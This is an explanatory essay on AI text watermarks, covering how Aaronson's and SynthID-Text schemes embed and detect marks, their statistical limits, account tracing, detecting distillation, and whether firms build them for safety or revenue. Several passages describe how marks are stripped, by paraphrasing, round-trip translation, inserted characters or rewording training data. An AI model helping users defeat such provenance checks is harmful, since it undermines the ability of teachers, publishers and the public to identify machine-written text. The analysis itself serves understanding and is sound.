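# Do AI companies build safety features for safety or for revenue? The case of text watermarks and how to test motives

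## What a text watermark does, and what is in dispute

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that an AI language model chooses. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone who holds the secret key can test a passage for it and estimate whether the model helped to write it. AI companies present watermarks as a safety feature, meaning a design choice or restriction that reduces harm to users or the public. Some critics consider watermarks a tracking device that companies present as safety. Others consider them a useful safety tool that companies are afraid to release because customers dislike it.

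Much of the technology goes back to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who designed a watermark while working at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he listed the harms he had in mind: students handing in machine-written essays, mass propaganda, and imitations of a person's writing style that could incriminate them. Nearly every misuse he could think of depended on hiding the model's involvement, so a hidden watermark would make most of them harder.

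In 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began watermarking Claude's text to comply with EU law. Some readers raised worries in reply to Aaronson's blog post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*. One asked whether the keys could be used to expose accounts that resell access to Claude. Another expected companies to eventually include user identities in the watermark, whatever they promise now. Yet in the same post, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders held back his own watermark, mostly because they feared customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark its text.

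### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" and will almost never be "sugary". The software uses a random number to choose between the two likely words.

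The watermark replaces that random number with the output of a pseudorandom function, whose inputs are the secret key and the last few tokens. The same inputs always give the same output, but it looks random to anyone without the key. The model still produces the same probability list, and the choice of token still looks random to the reader.

Aaronson explained his version in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Call the model's probability for token i p_i, and let the pseudorandom function give the same token a number r_i between 0 and 1. The software then chooses the token with the largest value of

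r_i^(1/p_i)

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.3 and "damp" 0.1, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. The formula yields about 0.32 for "grey", 0.70 for "overcast" and 0.03 for "damp", so the software writes "overcast". If the previous four words were different, the key would produce different numbers, and the software might well write "grey".

In the long run, this rule still chooses each word as often as its probability p_i implies, so "grey" comes up 60 percent of the time. Choosing the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is the same as choosing the smallest −ln(r_i)/p_i. When r_i is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p_i. The chance that event i happens first is its share of the total rate, and since the probabilities add up to 1, that share is exactly p_i.

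Some other watermarks raise the probability of tokens on a secret list, which alters what the model tends to write. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, call these schemes "distortion-based" and schemes like Aaronson's "distortion-free". The complaint that a watermark spoils the prose fits the distortion-based kind much better, which matters for any argument about lost customers.

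Even in a distortion-free scheme, using a single key means that the same prompt always gives the same answer, and a repeated phrase can send the model into a loop. Engineers have found several ways around this. Researchers at Meta, for instance, alternate at random between two keys (Sander, Chang and colleagues, *TextSeal*, 2026).

### How a detector finds it

The detector is the tool that uses the key to look for the mark. It does not need the user's prompt, the model or the probabilities. It takes the text, recomputes r for each token from the key and the preceding tokens, and adds up

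ln(1/(1 − r))

over the whole passage. A token with a high r adds a lot to the total. In the weather example, "overcast" adds about 2.3, while "grey" would have added 0.7. Because the software prefers tokens with a high r, marked text builds up a higher score than text from any other source.

To see how much higher, suppose a passage has 200 tokens and the model had two equally likely options at every step. If a person wrote the passage, the key had no influence on it, so the r values are random. Each token then adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The total is about 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

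If the watermarked model wrote the passage, each token is whichever of two candidates had the higher r. The higher of two random numbers tends to be large. Its probability density is 2r, a special case of a formula in *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026). The average contribution per token therefore rises from 1 to 1.5, and the total rises to about 300.

That is a gap of seven standard deviations. A human-written passage of this length would reach 300 about once in three billion tries, by the exact formula that Sander and colleagues give for unmarked text. But a company has to set its threshold below 300, or it would miss half of the marked passages. At 250, the detector would miss fewer than one marked passage in a thousand and wrongly flag about one unmarked passage in 2,000. At that rate, a university that checks 100,000 honest essays could falsely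 accuse about 50 students.

Detectors can also raise far more false alarms on real text than the usual approximations predict. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) found this in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, when they ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys. Repeated phrases caused much of the excess, because the same run of tokens produces the same r each time and the detector counts one coincidence repeatedly. An exact test that scored each repeated run only once brought the error rate back in line with theory. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, proposed a replacement for Aaronson's test that should, in theory, make better use of the same text.

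Anthropic describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that is related to Aaronson's but uses a different rule. Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws a set of candidates from the model's probability list, with likely tokens often appearing more than once, and pairs them off. A pseudorandom function of the key and the preceding four tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, and the higher number wins, with ties broken at random. The winners meet in the next round under a new function until one token remains. The detector then averages these numbers over the passage and checks whether the average is unusually high.

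So the figures of 200 and 300 illustrate the principle and don't measure Claude's performance. It is also unclear which method detects better. In tests of their own employers' products, Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text beat Aaronson's method on passages of equal length, while Sander and colleagues found that their extension of Aaronson's method beat SynthID-Text.

### What a watermark cannot do

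A watermark needs choices to work with, and the amount of choice varies enormously from text to text. The same arithmetic gives quite different results when the passage is short, or when the model is nearly certain of each token:

| Passage | Average score, unmarked | Standard deviation, unmarked | Average score, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, two equal options each | 200 | 14 | 300 |
| 20 tokens, two equal options each | 20 | 4.5 | 30 |
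| 200 tokens, one option at 99 percent and one at 1 percent | 200 | 14 | 210 |

A 20-token passage by a human would reach the marked average about 2 percent of the time, which is far too often to accuse anyone. In the last row, the two kinds of text are barely distinguishable. Aaronson told Filan that he had proved a general version of this for his scheme. The length of text a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is at each step, so halving the entropy means the detector needs about four times as much text.

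Tests on real models show the same weakness. In *TTMark* (2026), the SynthID-Text detector caught only 50.3 percent of marked passages from a small open model at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Computer code is even harder, and experts disagree about it. Aaronson told a skeptical reader that most code leaves plenty of room for a watermark, in variable names, spacing and the many ways to solve a small problem. But when Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models, detection on code stayed close to chance. Their measurement seems the better guide for now, at least for those models. Anthropic also says that code generally carries less of the mark.

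Rewriting weakens the signal too. Changing one token alters the r values of only the next few, so light editing removes only part of the mark. But in one of the settings that Fernandez and colleagues tried with Aaronson's scheme, replacing 30 percent of tokens at random cut the detection rate from 66 percent to 20 percent. A user who wants to remove the mark can have another model paraphrase the text, or translate it into French and back.

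A missing mark does not show that a human wrote the text. The text may be too short, someone may have reworded it, or it may come from a model that has no watermark or uses another company's key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that Claude's output can carry the mark when a person wrote the original and only asked Claude to translate or proofread it, so finding a mark does not prove that an AI wrote the original.

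Whether a watermark can be used to track users depends on what information it holds. A basic watermark indicates only whether a particular model was involved and holds nothing about the user. Some watermarks also carry a payload, which is additional information such as a date or an account number. Fernandez and colleagues showed how to hide a short message that identifies the version of the model. Anthropic says that neither Claude's watermark nor its key holds anything that could identify a user or an organization.

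Outsiders cannot check whether a company uses its watermark to identify customers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and then see which key matches a leaked text, without adding anything to the text. No experiment on the output would reveal this, so neither the company nor its critics can prove their case that way, but an independent audit of the keys could settle the question.

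### Motive, effect and two kinds of cynicism

Even a full audit would show only what a watermark can do, while the dispute is about why companies build it. A motive is a reason without which the company would have decided otherwise. An effect is anything that follows from the decision, whether or not anyone wanted it. A company might build a watermark to expose propaganda and later find that it also helps catch a competitor copying its model. That benefit would not show that money was the motive. Likewise, a watermark built for money could still help a newspaper spot a fake letter.

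It also matters whose decision is in question. Aaronson's reasons for designing a watermark are on record, but he did not decide whether OpenAI would release it.

Cynics about these decisions tend to make one of two claims, which are easily confused. The *revenue claim* is that a company built a safety feature mainly because the feature earns or protects money, and that safety is a pretext. The *cost-limit claim* is that companies keep safety features only while they lose few sales by doing so. The cost-limit claim can be true even if a company's concern for safety is sincere.

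The two claims predict different decisions when a feature would lose customers. Suppose a company expects a watermark to reduce its sales by $50 million a year. If the revenue claim is right, the company also expects the watermark to earn or protect a larger amount, say $80 million, perhaps by exposing resellers, so it will release the watermark despite complaints. If the cost-limit claim is right, the watermark benefits the public but brings in no money to offset the lost sales, so the company will shelve it.

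The contrast is less clear in practice, because the $80 million might turn out to be $10 million. A company that cared only about money would then shelve the watermark too, so a shelved feature does not by itself refute the revenue claim. Stronger evidence against that claim would be a company that expected a net loss from the beginning and built the watermark anyway. Releasing a watermark that drives away many customers counts against the cost-limit claim, but it does not establish the revenue claim, since a legal duty or a real concern for safety could lead to the same decision.

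## The case that safety tools are built to make money

In its strongest form, the revenue claim about text watermarks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies answer to investors, so they build what they expect to earn or protect money.
2. A watermark has several uses that earn or protect money.
3. A watermark does little to protect the public, because anyone who wants to remove it can.
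4. The paying uses therefore explain why companies build watermarks, and safety is a pretext.

Few critics defend all four steps together, but Danylo Yakymenko comes close. In a comment on Aaronson's 2026 post, Yakymenko argued that watermarks "don't stop any real criminals" and that American AI companies could use them for "regulatory, economic, and monopolistic capture". The readers who asked about resold accounts and user identities raised other parts of premise 2.

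The case for premise 1 rests on the cost of staying competitive. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars, and most of that money comes from investors and from technology companies that supply computing power. If an AI company seems to put other goals ahead of profit, its backers can fund a rival instead. So even founders who sincerely hold those other goals have to act much like founders who only want profit. Some people who work on AI policy conclude that the public should treat AI labs as ordinary profit-maximizing companies, regardless of their charters.

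Talk of safety can also be good marketing. In *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant argues that OpenAI used terms such as "safe AI" to attract headlines, goodwill and idealistic researchers. In 2019, OpenAI let reporters try a text generator that it called too dangerous to release. According to Merchant, this drew more interest than any OpenAI news since the company's founding. The next month, OpenAI announced a new structure that would help it raise money from investors.

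Merchant considers it "immaterial" whether the people involved believe in the risks, and grants that many clearly do. His evidence is therefore about the effects of talking about safety. It suggests that such talk is profitable, but not that OpenAI would have talked differently if it were unprofitable.

Premise 2 depends on the details of each paying use, and some of them hold up much better than others.

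### Tracing text to an account

A company could trace text to an account by giving each account its own watermark key or by encoding the account number in the watermark. Aaronson told a reader that a watermark could indicate the model and "maybe a few bits of additional information". That wouldn't be enough to identify one account among a million, which takes 20 bits (2^20 is just over a million).

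With separate keys, the main difficulty is coincidence. In the earlier 200-token example, an innocent passage reaches the marked average of 300 with any one key about 3.4 times in ten billion, but every extra key gives coincidence another chance. Fernandez and colleagues give the probability that at least one of M keys matches as

1 − (1 − p)^M

where p is the probability for a single key. For the 200-token passage, this works out as follows:

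| Number of accounts | Chance that an innocent passage matches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 29 percent |

A company with a million accounts could therefore trace passages of this length fairly safely if it kept the threshold high. A threshold of 250 might be enough for a single key, but it would be useless here because around 500 of the million accounts would match by chance. But at 300, the detector misses half of the marked passages.

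Longer text solves both problems. With 400 tokens, a threshold of 540 would catch more than 99 percent of marked passages, and only about one in 8,000 unmarked passages would match any of a million accounts. The model often has less choice of tokens in real text than in this example, so a company would need even longer passages.

*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proposes a way to support many more accounts. Some tokens carry a mark that all accounts share, and the rest identify the account. The detector checks for the shared mark first, so adding accounts doesn't make it more likely to flag human writing as the model's. The drawback is that each test uses fewer tokens.

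Computing power is no obstacle. Sander and colleagues timed a basic detector at 0.007 milliseconds per token. At that speed, checking 200 tokens against a million keys takes about 23 minutes. Tracing is feasible, then, and whether a company does it is a design choice. (Anthropic says that it doesn't.)

It is less clear that tracing would make money. To identify the resold accounts, a company that keeps logs can buy access from the reseller, send an unusual question and look up which account passed it on, without needing a watermark. A watermark would be more useful when text surfaces with no clue to its origin, such as a leaked document or propaganda, though the public also benefits from tracing propaganda. Tracing could also expose someone who splits a harmful project across several accounts to avoid notice, because text from one account would turn up as input to another.

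Some tracking has nothing to do with money. Mahesh Balan, another of Aaronson's readers, described a plan at Claremont Graduate University to watermark the output of a model the university runs, so that staff can check that students used that model, not another, for their assignments.

### Catching rivals that copy a model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often a competitor's. It lets a company copy abilities that a rival spent heavily to develop. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) states that AI companies struggle to prevent theft and enforce their licenses because they can't easily track how others use their models. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, also treats protecting intellectual property as a major use of watermarks, although it found that some watermarks make a model noticeably less useful.

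A watermark can help because a model trained on marked text picks up a faint version of the mark. Researchers call such text "radioactive". In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had one of Meta's Llama models write 100,000 instructions with answers, using a watermark that favors tokens on a secret list. They then trained an older Llama model on several mixtures of marked and unmarked examples.

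An ordinary detector does poorly on the suspect model's output, because that model has learned the pattern only for word sequences that appeared in its training data. The researchers instead gave the suspect model fresh marked text from the original model and checked which token it would choose next at each point. If it chooses tokens from the secret list more often than expected by chance, it probably learned from marked text.

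With full access to the suspect model, the test worked when only 5 percent of the training data carried the mark, and chance would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tries. Most commercial rivals offer access only through a public interface, where the test required about 10 percent marked data and roughly 10,000 queries. If the original company had kept a record of the answers it gave the suspect, 1 percent was enough even through the public interface.

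Mistakes in the test can lead to false accusations. When the researchers also scored word sequences that the suspect model could have copied from the marked prompts, the test flagged innocent models with near certainty. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a similar problem with an older method that swaps synonyms. In tests on one Llama model, it raised a false alarm 76 percent of the time after five queries and every time after twenty.

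In their 2026 paper on TextSeal, Meta's watermark, Sander and colleagues examined whether watermarks can reveal that one reasoning model was trained on another's output. They trained a small model on a larger one's solutions to math problems, and all three watermarks they tested, including SynthID-Text, left a clear trace in the small model. The conditions favored detection, since the researchers had full access to the small model and knew exactly which solutions it had trained on. A watermark can help a company prove that a rival copied its model, but it doesn't make the copy any worse. The small model's score on a standard math test rose from 64.5 percent to between 75 and 80 percent, whether or not the solutions were watermarked.

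A rival can also try to remove the evidence. In 2024 experiments by Sander and colleagues, a second round of training on human-written text raised the odds of the result arising by chance from about 1 in 10^15 to about 1 in 10^8, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models could lose a learned watermark after training on ordinary text, but it looked for the watermark in the models' output, which is a less sensitive test.

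Paraphrasing is a bigger threat because, according to *Asking Back* (2026), a rival who rewords the answers before training on them can remove the mark and keep the knowledge. The paper proposes hiding the mark in how a model interacts with its users instead of in its choice of words. Copied models reproduced that behavior with 45 to 89 percent fidelity, depending on the model family.

*Watermark Basins* (2026) addresses a different weakness. The 2024 test for public interfaces works only where the same word sequences recur. The new method uses a third model that has never seen the watermark. It compares how training on the suspect's answers would shift that model's parameters with how training on the original model's marked answers would shift them. If the suspect is a copy, its answers should fit the real key better than decoy keys that the company never used.

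The number of preceding tokens that a watermark feeds into its pseudorandom function bears on motive because it strongly affects how much of the mark a copied model inherits. Sander and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Aaronson's scheme and training data that was entirely marked. With one preceding token, the probability of so strong a signal arising by chance was about 1 in 10^47. With four, it was about 1 in 600.

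The published version of SynthID-Text bases the watermark for each token on the four tokens before it. A company that mainly wanted to catch copying would have reason to use fewer. This is only a hint about motive, because using fewer tokens also tends to make the text more repetitive, and a company that used more could partly offset the weaker detection by testing more output.

The best evidence that watermarks are built for revenue is how researchers at Meta describe their own work. In 2024, Sander and colleagues called the ability to detect copying a "side effect" of a watermark intended to detect machine-written text. By 2026, "Distillation Protection" was in the title of the TextSeal paper. So at least some people at Meta value watermarks for commercial reasons. But the TextSeal paper also lists detecting AI text and complying with the law as purposes, and a research paper doesn't show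 why executives would put a watermark into a product.

### Keeping a company's own text out of its training data

AI companies train new models on text from the web, and much of that text now comes from older models. A company that can't recognize its own output risks training a new model on the mistakes of the last one. If it watermarks its output, it can check every page it collects for the watermark and discard the matches. One reader of Aaronson's 2022 lecture asked whether OpenAI expected to use his watermark for this.

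Text watermarking is older than chatbots. In 2011, Ashish Venugopal and four colleagues, most of them at Google, published a watermark for machine translation. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) cites their work. A translation system usually has several good candidates for each sentence. Their method converted each candidate into a string of 0s and 1s and favored candidates with more 1s than chance would give, if they were nearly as good as the best one.

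Google's translation system learned from matching pages in different languages, and some of those pages were likely to be its own translations. A watermark could keep them out of the training data, which was useful whether or not anyone worried about dangerous AI. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021) had a different business purpose, protecting paid text services from copying, and used the 2011 method as a point of comparison.

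Watermarks are better suited to filtering training data than to tracing or catching copies. Most people who post AI text online have no reason to hide it from a company that collects web pages. False positives also matter less. A threshold that wrongly flags one human page in 2,000 would be alarming in a university, but here it would only cause the company to discard a few usable pages. At the speed Sander and colleagues measured, one machine could check a trillion tokens in 81 days, and a thousand machines could do it in about two hours.

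The filter misses text from rivals' models, but it might also have a safety benefit. A model that learns to predict text learns something about whoever produced it. Some safety researchers worry that a model trained on a lot of AI output could learn to imitate other AI systems, including untrustworthy ones.

### Selling access to the detector

Since detection requires the key, a company could charge universities, publishers or employers to use its detector. There is clearly demand. Aaronson says fellow academics have been begging him for a way to tell whether students are using AI to cheat.

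Google comes closest to what a critic would predict, because it has tightly restricted who can test text for Gemini's watermark. But restricting access isn't the same as selling it, and the restriction has a good safety reason. A commenter on *Watermarking text?*, a 2023 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that people with access to a detector can keep editing a text until the detector no longer flags it.

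A watermark detector would also be hard to sell. It works only on one company's text, so a university would need a detector from every major AI company and would still miss text from models that don't watermark. Aaronson currently sends his colleagues to Pangram, a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks. A company that charged for its own detector would have to compete with such tools.

### Making life harder for rivals

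A law that requires watermarks could favor some AI companies over others. A company that runs its model on its own servers controls the software that chooses each token, so it can easily add a mark. A company that lets people download its model can't ensure that its text is marked, because users can delete the code that adds the mark. Developers could train the mark into the model itself, but *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* showed that further training can remove it.

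In 2023, a commenter on Language Log wrote that if Congress required watermarks, it would be very bad news for Meta, which was giving its model away. Critics call it regulatory capture when established companies support a rule because their rivals will find it harder to follow. Yakymenko's warning about monopoly is one such criticism, and Yakymenko also accused American AI companies of trying to discredit open models.

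Other cynics argue that companies' safety promises change little. In July 2023, seven companies, including Meta, promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI content. Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, said that such voluntary promises let AI companies "ease regulatory pressure" while they continue as before. Language Log quoted Cahn and dismissed the promises as "PR cosmetics".

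Some critics think companies want a legal duty to watermark, while others think companies watermark voluntarily to avoid one. Both could be right about different companies. But a critic who uses whichever explanation fits can attribute any behavior to greed, and then no behavior counts as evidence. The regulatory capture argument needs more specific evidence, such as records of a company lobbying for a rule because open models could not comply with it.

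Some people with no product to sell also support mandatory marking. Aaronson hoped California would require marking for text, because a rule that applied to every company would have removed the fear that held OpenAI back. But the state's lawmakers covered only audio and visual content.

### Do the premises support the conclusion?

Premise 1 plausibly describes the pressure on AI companies, but it is less convincing as an account of every decision they make. Investors don't review each feature, and a company under pressure to make money can still spend some of it on other goals. If a critic insists that anything a company does must be for profit, the revenue claim becomes true by definition and no longer depends on any facts about watermarks.

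Premise 2 is true if it means only that the watermark could be used to make money, but that doesn't show the company built it for that reason. A reader's suggestion that the keys could expose resellers is not good evidence of such a motive, but a budget request that justified the watermark by the number of resellers it would expose would be.

The order of events does little to support the critic's case. Aaronson designed his watermark in 2022, two years before Sander and colleagues showed that marks of this type survive in copied models. Someone at OpenAI could have guessed this earlier, since other researchers had demonstrated the same effect with images in 2020, but the critic would need some record that anyone did.

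Premise 3 is true of determined evaders, but they aren't the only people who misuse AI. Suppose 1,000 students hand in AI-written essays and 700 of them don't edit the text. A detector that catches 90 percent of the unedited essays and none of the others would find 630. A company could sincerely want that result while knowing the detector will miss students who edit the text.

Premise 3 also undermines much of premise 2. A company that copies a rival's model has the engineers, the money and a strong reason to paraphrase all of the model's output before training on it. A reseller who fears exposure can also run the text through a second model. A critic who argues that watermarks are too easy to remove to protect the public must therefore accept that they won't reliably catch these companies and resellers either.

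Filtering training data avoids this problem because hardly anyone tries to defeat the filter. That makes it the most convincing of the commercial uses, but it explains only part of what a company does when it presents a watermark as a safety feature. A company can clean its own training data with a key and a private detector, without announcing the watermark or letting outsiders test for it.

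## The case that safety tools put sales at risk

The commercial-risk argument holds that if a safety feature threatens sales, a company cannot have built it for revenue. Once teachers, editors and clients can test for a watermark, some customers may leave, because many people who pay for an AI model would rather not reveal that they used it. A company that uses a watermark only to filter its own training data loses no customers, because nobody else can test for the mark. The main evidence for the argument is a watermark that OpenAI finished but never released.

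### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

Aaronson worked out his scheme in the fall of 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested a prototype. Aaronson hoped at the time that OpenAI would include the scheme in future GPT releases, and *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* reproduces the passage where he said so. He also gave talks about the scheme, including one at Anthropic.

Most of what outsiders know about the next two years comes from a Wall Street Journal article of August 4, 2024, by Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum, who drew on internal documents. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes its main findings. OpenAI had debated the project for roughly two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. Releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to a person familiar with the matter. The news site OODA Loop quotes another passage, which describes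 employees as torn between the company's stated commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users.

In *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69 percent of ChatGPT users expected such technology to cause false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

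These results are compatible. People in general would like to know when they are reading AI text, but most of them don't pay OpenAI for that knowledge. A watermark would reveal when ChatGPT's users had used AI, and OpenAI depends on those users for its income.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. On the day the article appeared, the company updated *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The update describes the watermark as highly accurate and able to survive local edits. But a user could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking for a special character between every two words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. It pointed out that even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume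 of text.

Ease of removal can't be the whole explanation, because in the same post OpenAI reports that it attaches metadata to its AI images and concedes that people can strip it out. OpenAI can partly justify this difference, since it considered fake images and audio more dangerous than text at the time, and signed metadata produces no false positives.

The concern about stigma is harder to separate from the concern about sales. A commenter on the Language Log post described a professor, a fluent but non-native English speaker, who drafts routine emails with ChatGPT and then corrects them. A detector could embarrass him even though he has done nothing wrong. He is also a customer who might leave, so sympathy for him and fear of losing him would lead OpenAI to the same decision.

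Aaronson, who was there, considers the fear of losing customers the main reason. He isn't neutral, since he wanted OpenAI to use his invention, and he didn't make the decision. But the internal surveys and the reported debate support his view. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism*, he also recalls a concern unrelated to sales, which was that attackers could use a public detector too. Most likely, several concerns counted against release and the commercial one counted most.

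### How large a loss the survey predicts

In the survey, 30 percent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. BGR, a technology news site, exaggerated this finding when it reported that about a third of users would stop using ChatGPT.

The effect on total use depends heavily on how much these users cut back. If 30 percent of users cut their use by a fifth, total use falls by 6 percent (0.30 × 0.20). If they cut it by half, total use falls by 15 percent. If only a third of them follow through, and cut their use by a fifth, total use falls by 2 percent. These figures assume that the unhappy users use ChatGPT as much as the average user does. If they account for half of all use, perhaps because they are students who write every essay with ChatGPT, a cut of a fifth lowers total use by 10 percent.

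Stated intentions also predict behavior poorly. It is easier to threaten to leave in a survey than to switch to a new service. On the other hand, some people who want to hide their use of AI may not admit it to the company asking. Lower use also doesn't necessarily mean lower revenue, because when people on a free plan use ChatGPT less, OpenAI spends less on computing.

### Why no company wanted to go first

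The condition about a rival matters as much as the percentage. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicted this problem in *Watermarking is a No-Go*, a letter in the company's newsletter, The Batch. A marketer who wants a high search ranking, or a student who isn't allowed to use AI, will prefer a service that doesn't watermark its text. A company that does will therefore lose customers to competitors, even if watermarking would benefit society.

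As a made-up example, suppose two companies, A and B, each earn 100. If only one marks its text, it loses 6 to the other, in line with the 6 percent estimate above. If both do, customers have fewer alternatives, and each company loses only 1. Each company also values its own marking at 2, because marking improves its reputation or because its leaders care about the public benefit.

| Who marks | Payoffs to A and B, no law | Payoffs to A and B, fine of 10 for not marking |
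|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100, 100 | 90, 90 |
| Only A | 96, 106 | 96, 96 |
| Only B | 106, 96 | 96, 96 |
| Both | 101, 101 | 101, 101 |

Without a law, A does better by not marking, whatever B does. It gets 100 instead of 96 if B doesn't mark, and 106 instead of 101 if B does. B faces the same choice, so neither company marks and each gets 100, although both would prefer the 101 they would each get if both marked. This is a collective-action problem, and it is why Aaronson wanted California to require marking.

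The fine reverses the choice without either company having to care more about safety. A now does better by marking its text, whatever B does, with 96 instead of 90 or 101 instead of 96. Any fine above 5 would be enough, because 5 is the most a company can gain by leaving its text unmarked.

A joint standard with no penalty is weaker. After both companies sign, each can still raise its payoff from 101 to 106 by breaking its promise, and readers won't notice because they can't see the mark. Ng expected some companies to talk about developing watermarks without using them. Companies are more likely to keep to the standard if outsiders have a detector and each company promises to mark its text only as long as the other does. If one then cheats, the other stops marking too, and both end up worse off than if they had kept marking.

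A and B also have other competitors. Ng doubted that a mandate in one country would work, because providers elsewhere would ignore it. Suppose customers can switch to those providers so easily that A and B each lose 4 instead of 1 when both mark their text. They then earn 98 each, less than the 100 they earn when neither does, so they have no reason to agree on a standard. The fine of 10 still gets A and B to mark their text, but more of the unmarked text now comes from companies that the law doesn't reach.

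### Is the text worse, or do users dislike being detectable?

Customers could object to a watermark because it spoils the text or because it reveals that they used AI. The best evidence on quality comes from Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million Gemini responses, some of which had the SynthID-Text watermark. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent. Both differences favored the watermarked text but were small enough to be chance. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

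John Gruber, a technology blogger, rejects this evidence in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He says nobody clicks thumbs down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been slightly better. He also considers Gemini's prose too mediocre for anyone to notice further damage. He argues that a watermark must make text worse by definition, because it sometimes replaces the model's best word with another.

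Gruber is right that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, but his argument from definition fails. A chatbot already picks between "bananas" and "pineapple" at random, and a distortion-free watermark doesn't change the odds. Gruber describes a distortion-based watermark, which does change them. Google's live test used a distortion-free mode, although SynthID-Text also has a mode that gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark, according to Nature Asia.

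The programmer Daniel Jalkut argues in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that a watermark could only corrupt writing that already existed, and this one takes effect while the model is still choosing the words. In a follow-up post that one of Aaronson's readers quotes, Gruber accepted that a harmless watermark might be possible but still thought it "highly unlikely".

Google's test measured how people rated the text, not how they would feel if a teacher or client could find out where it came from. If quality is unchanged, most of the commercial danger must come from customers who dislike that possibility or who wrongly believe that quality has suffered. The company loses just as much revenue when a customer cancels because of a mistaken belief as when the complaint is accurate.

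### The backlash against Claude in August 2026

Anthropic's announcement, in the second week of August 2026, showed much more clearly how customers react. Gruber's post was one of the fiercest responses. Besides the choice of words, he objected to Claude marking even private answers that nobody else would read, and to anything but his own needs influencing text written for him. He also thought a company worth as much as Anthropic should be able to apply an EU rule only in the EU.

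Gruber then urged OpenAI to promise that ChatGPT would never watermark text unless the user asked. This is the temptation in the table, where a company can win customers by refusing to watermark text when its rival does. The technology investor M.G. Siegler, in *You Gotta Fight For Your Write*, likewise predicted that people would use tools that watermark text less, and that those with the most to hide would switch to other tools.

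Other critics objected to how watermarking treats writing. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care* quotes the journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis, who complained that Anthropic treats words as "fungible".

The customers who canceled had more practical worries. Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates* summarizes interviews by Business Insider. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a Czech freelance developer, feared that clients who found a mark on his code would doubt that he had written it, or even penalize him under his contract. Richard Echols, an AI consultant in Georgia, feared that the mark would show up in documents he had written himself and only edited with Claude. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, worried about workplaces and universities with strict rules on AI. He was moving to Cursor and Grok, according to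 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026).

Some of these fears were exaggerated, since light proofreading leaves few words that could carry the watermark. But they were fears of detection, and the timing supports that reading. On August 14, after these customers had canceled, Anthropic was still describing the watermark as something that future Claude models would have, so the customers were probably reacting to the news and not to any decline in the text they were getting.

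Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favors watermarking, tried to explain why so many people were angry about a change he considers free and harmless. He put general hostility to Anthropic first, noting that Google had marked Gemini's text for two years without a similar outcry. Many people also didn't know that a chatbot's answers are already random, or didn't believe that a watermark could leave quality intact. Others disliked any change that wasn't made for their benefit, and some wanted to pass off AI writing as their own. He took a few objections seriously, including that cheats could remove the mark and then cite its absence as proof of innocence.

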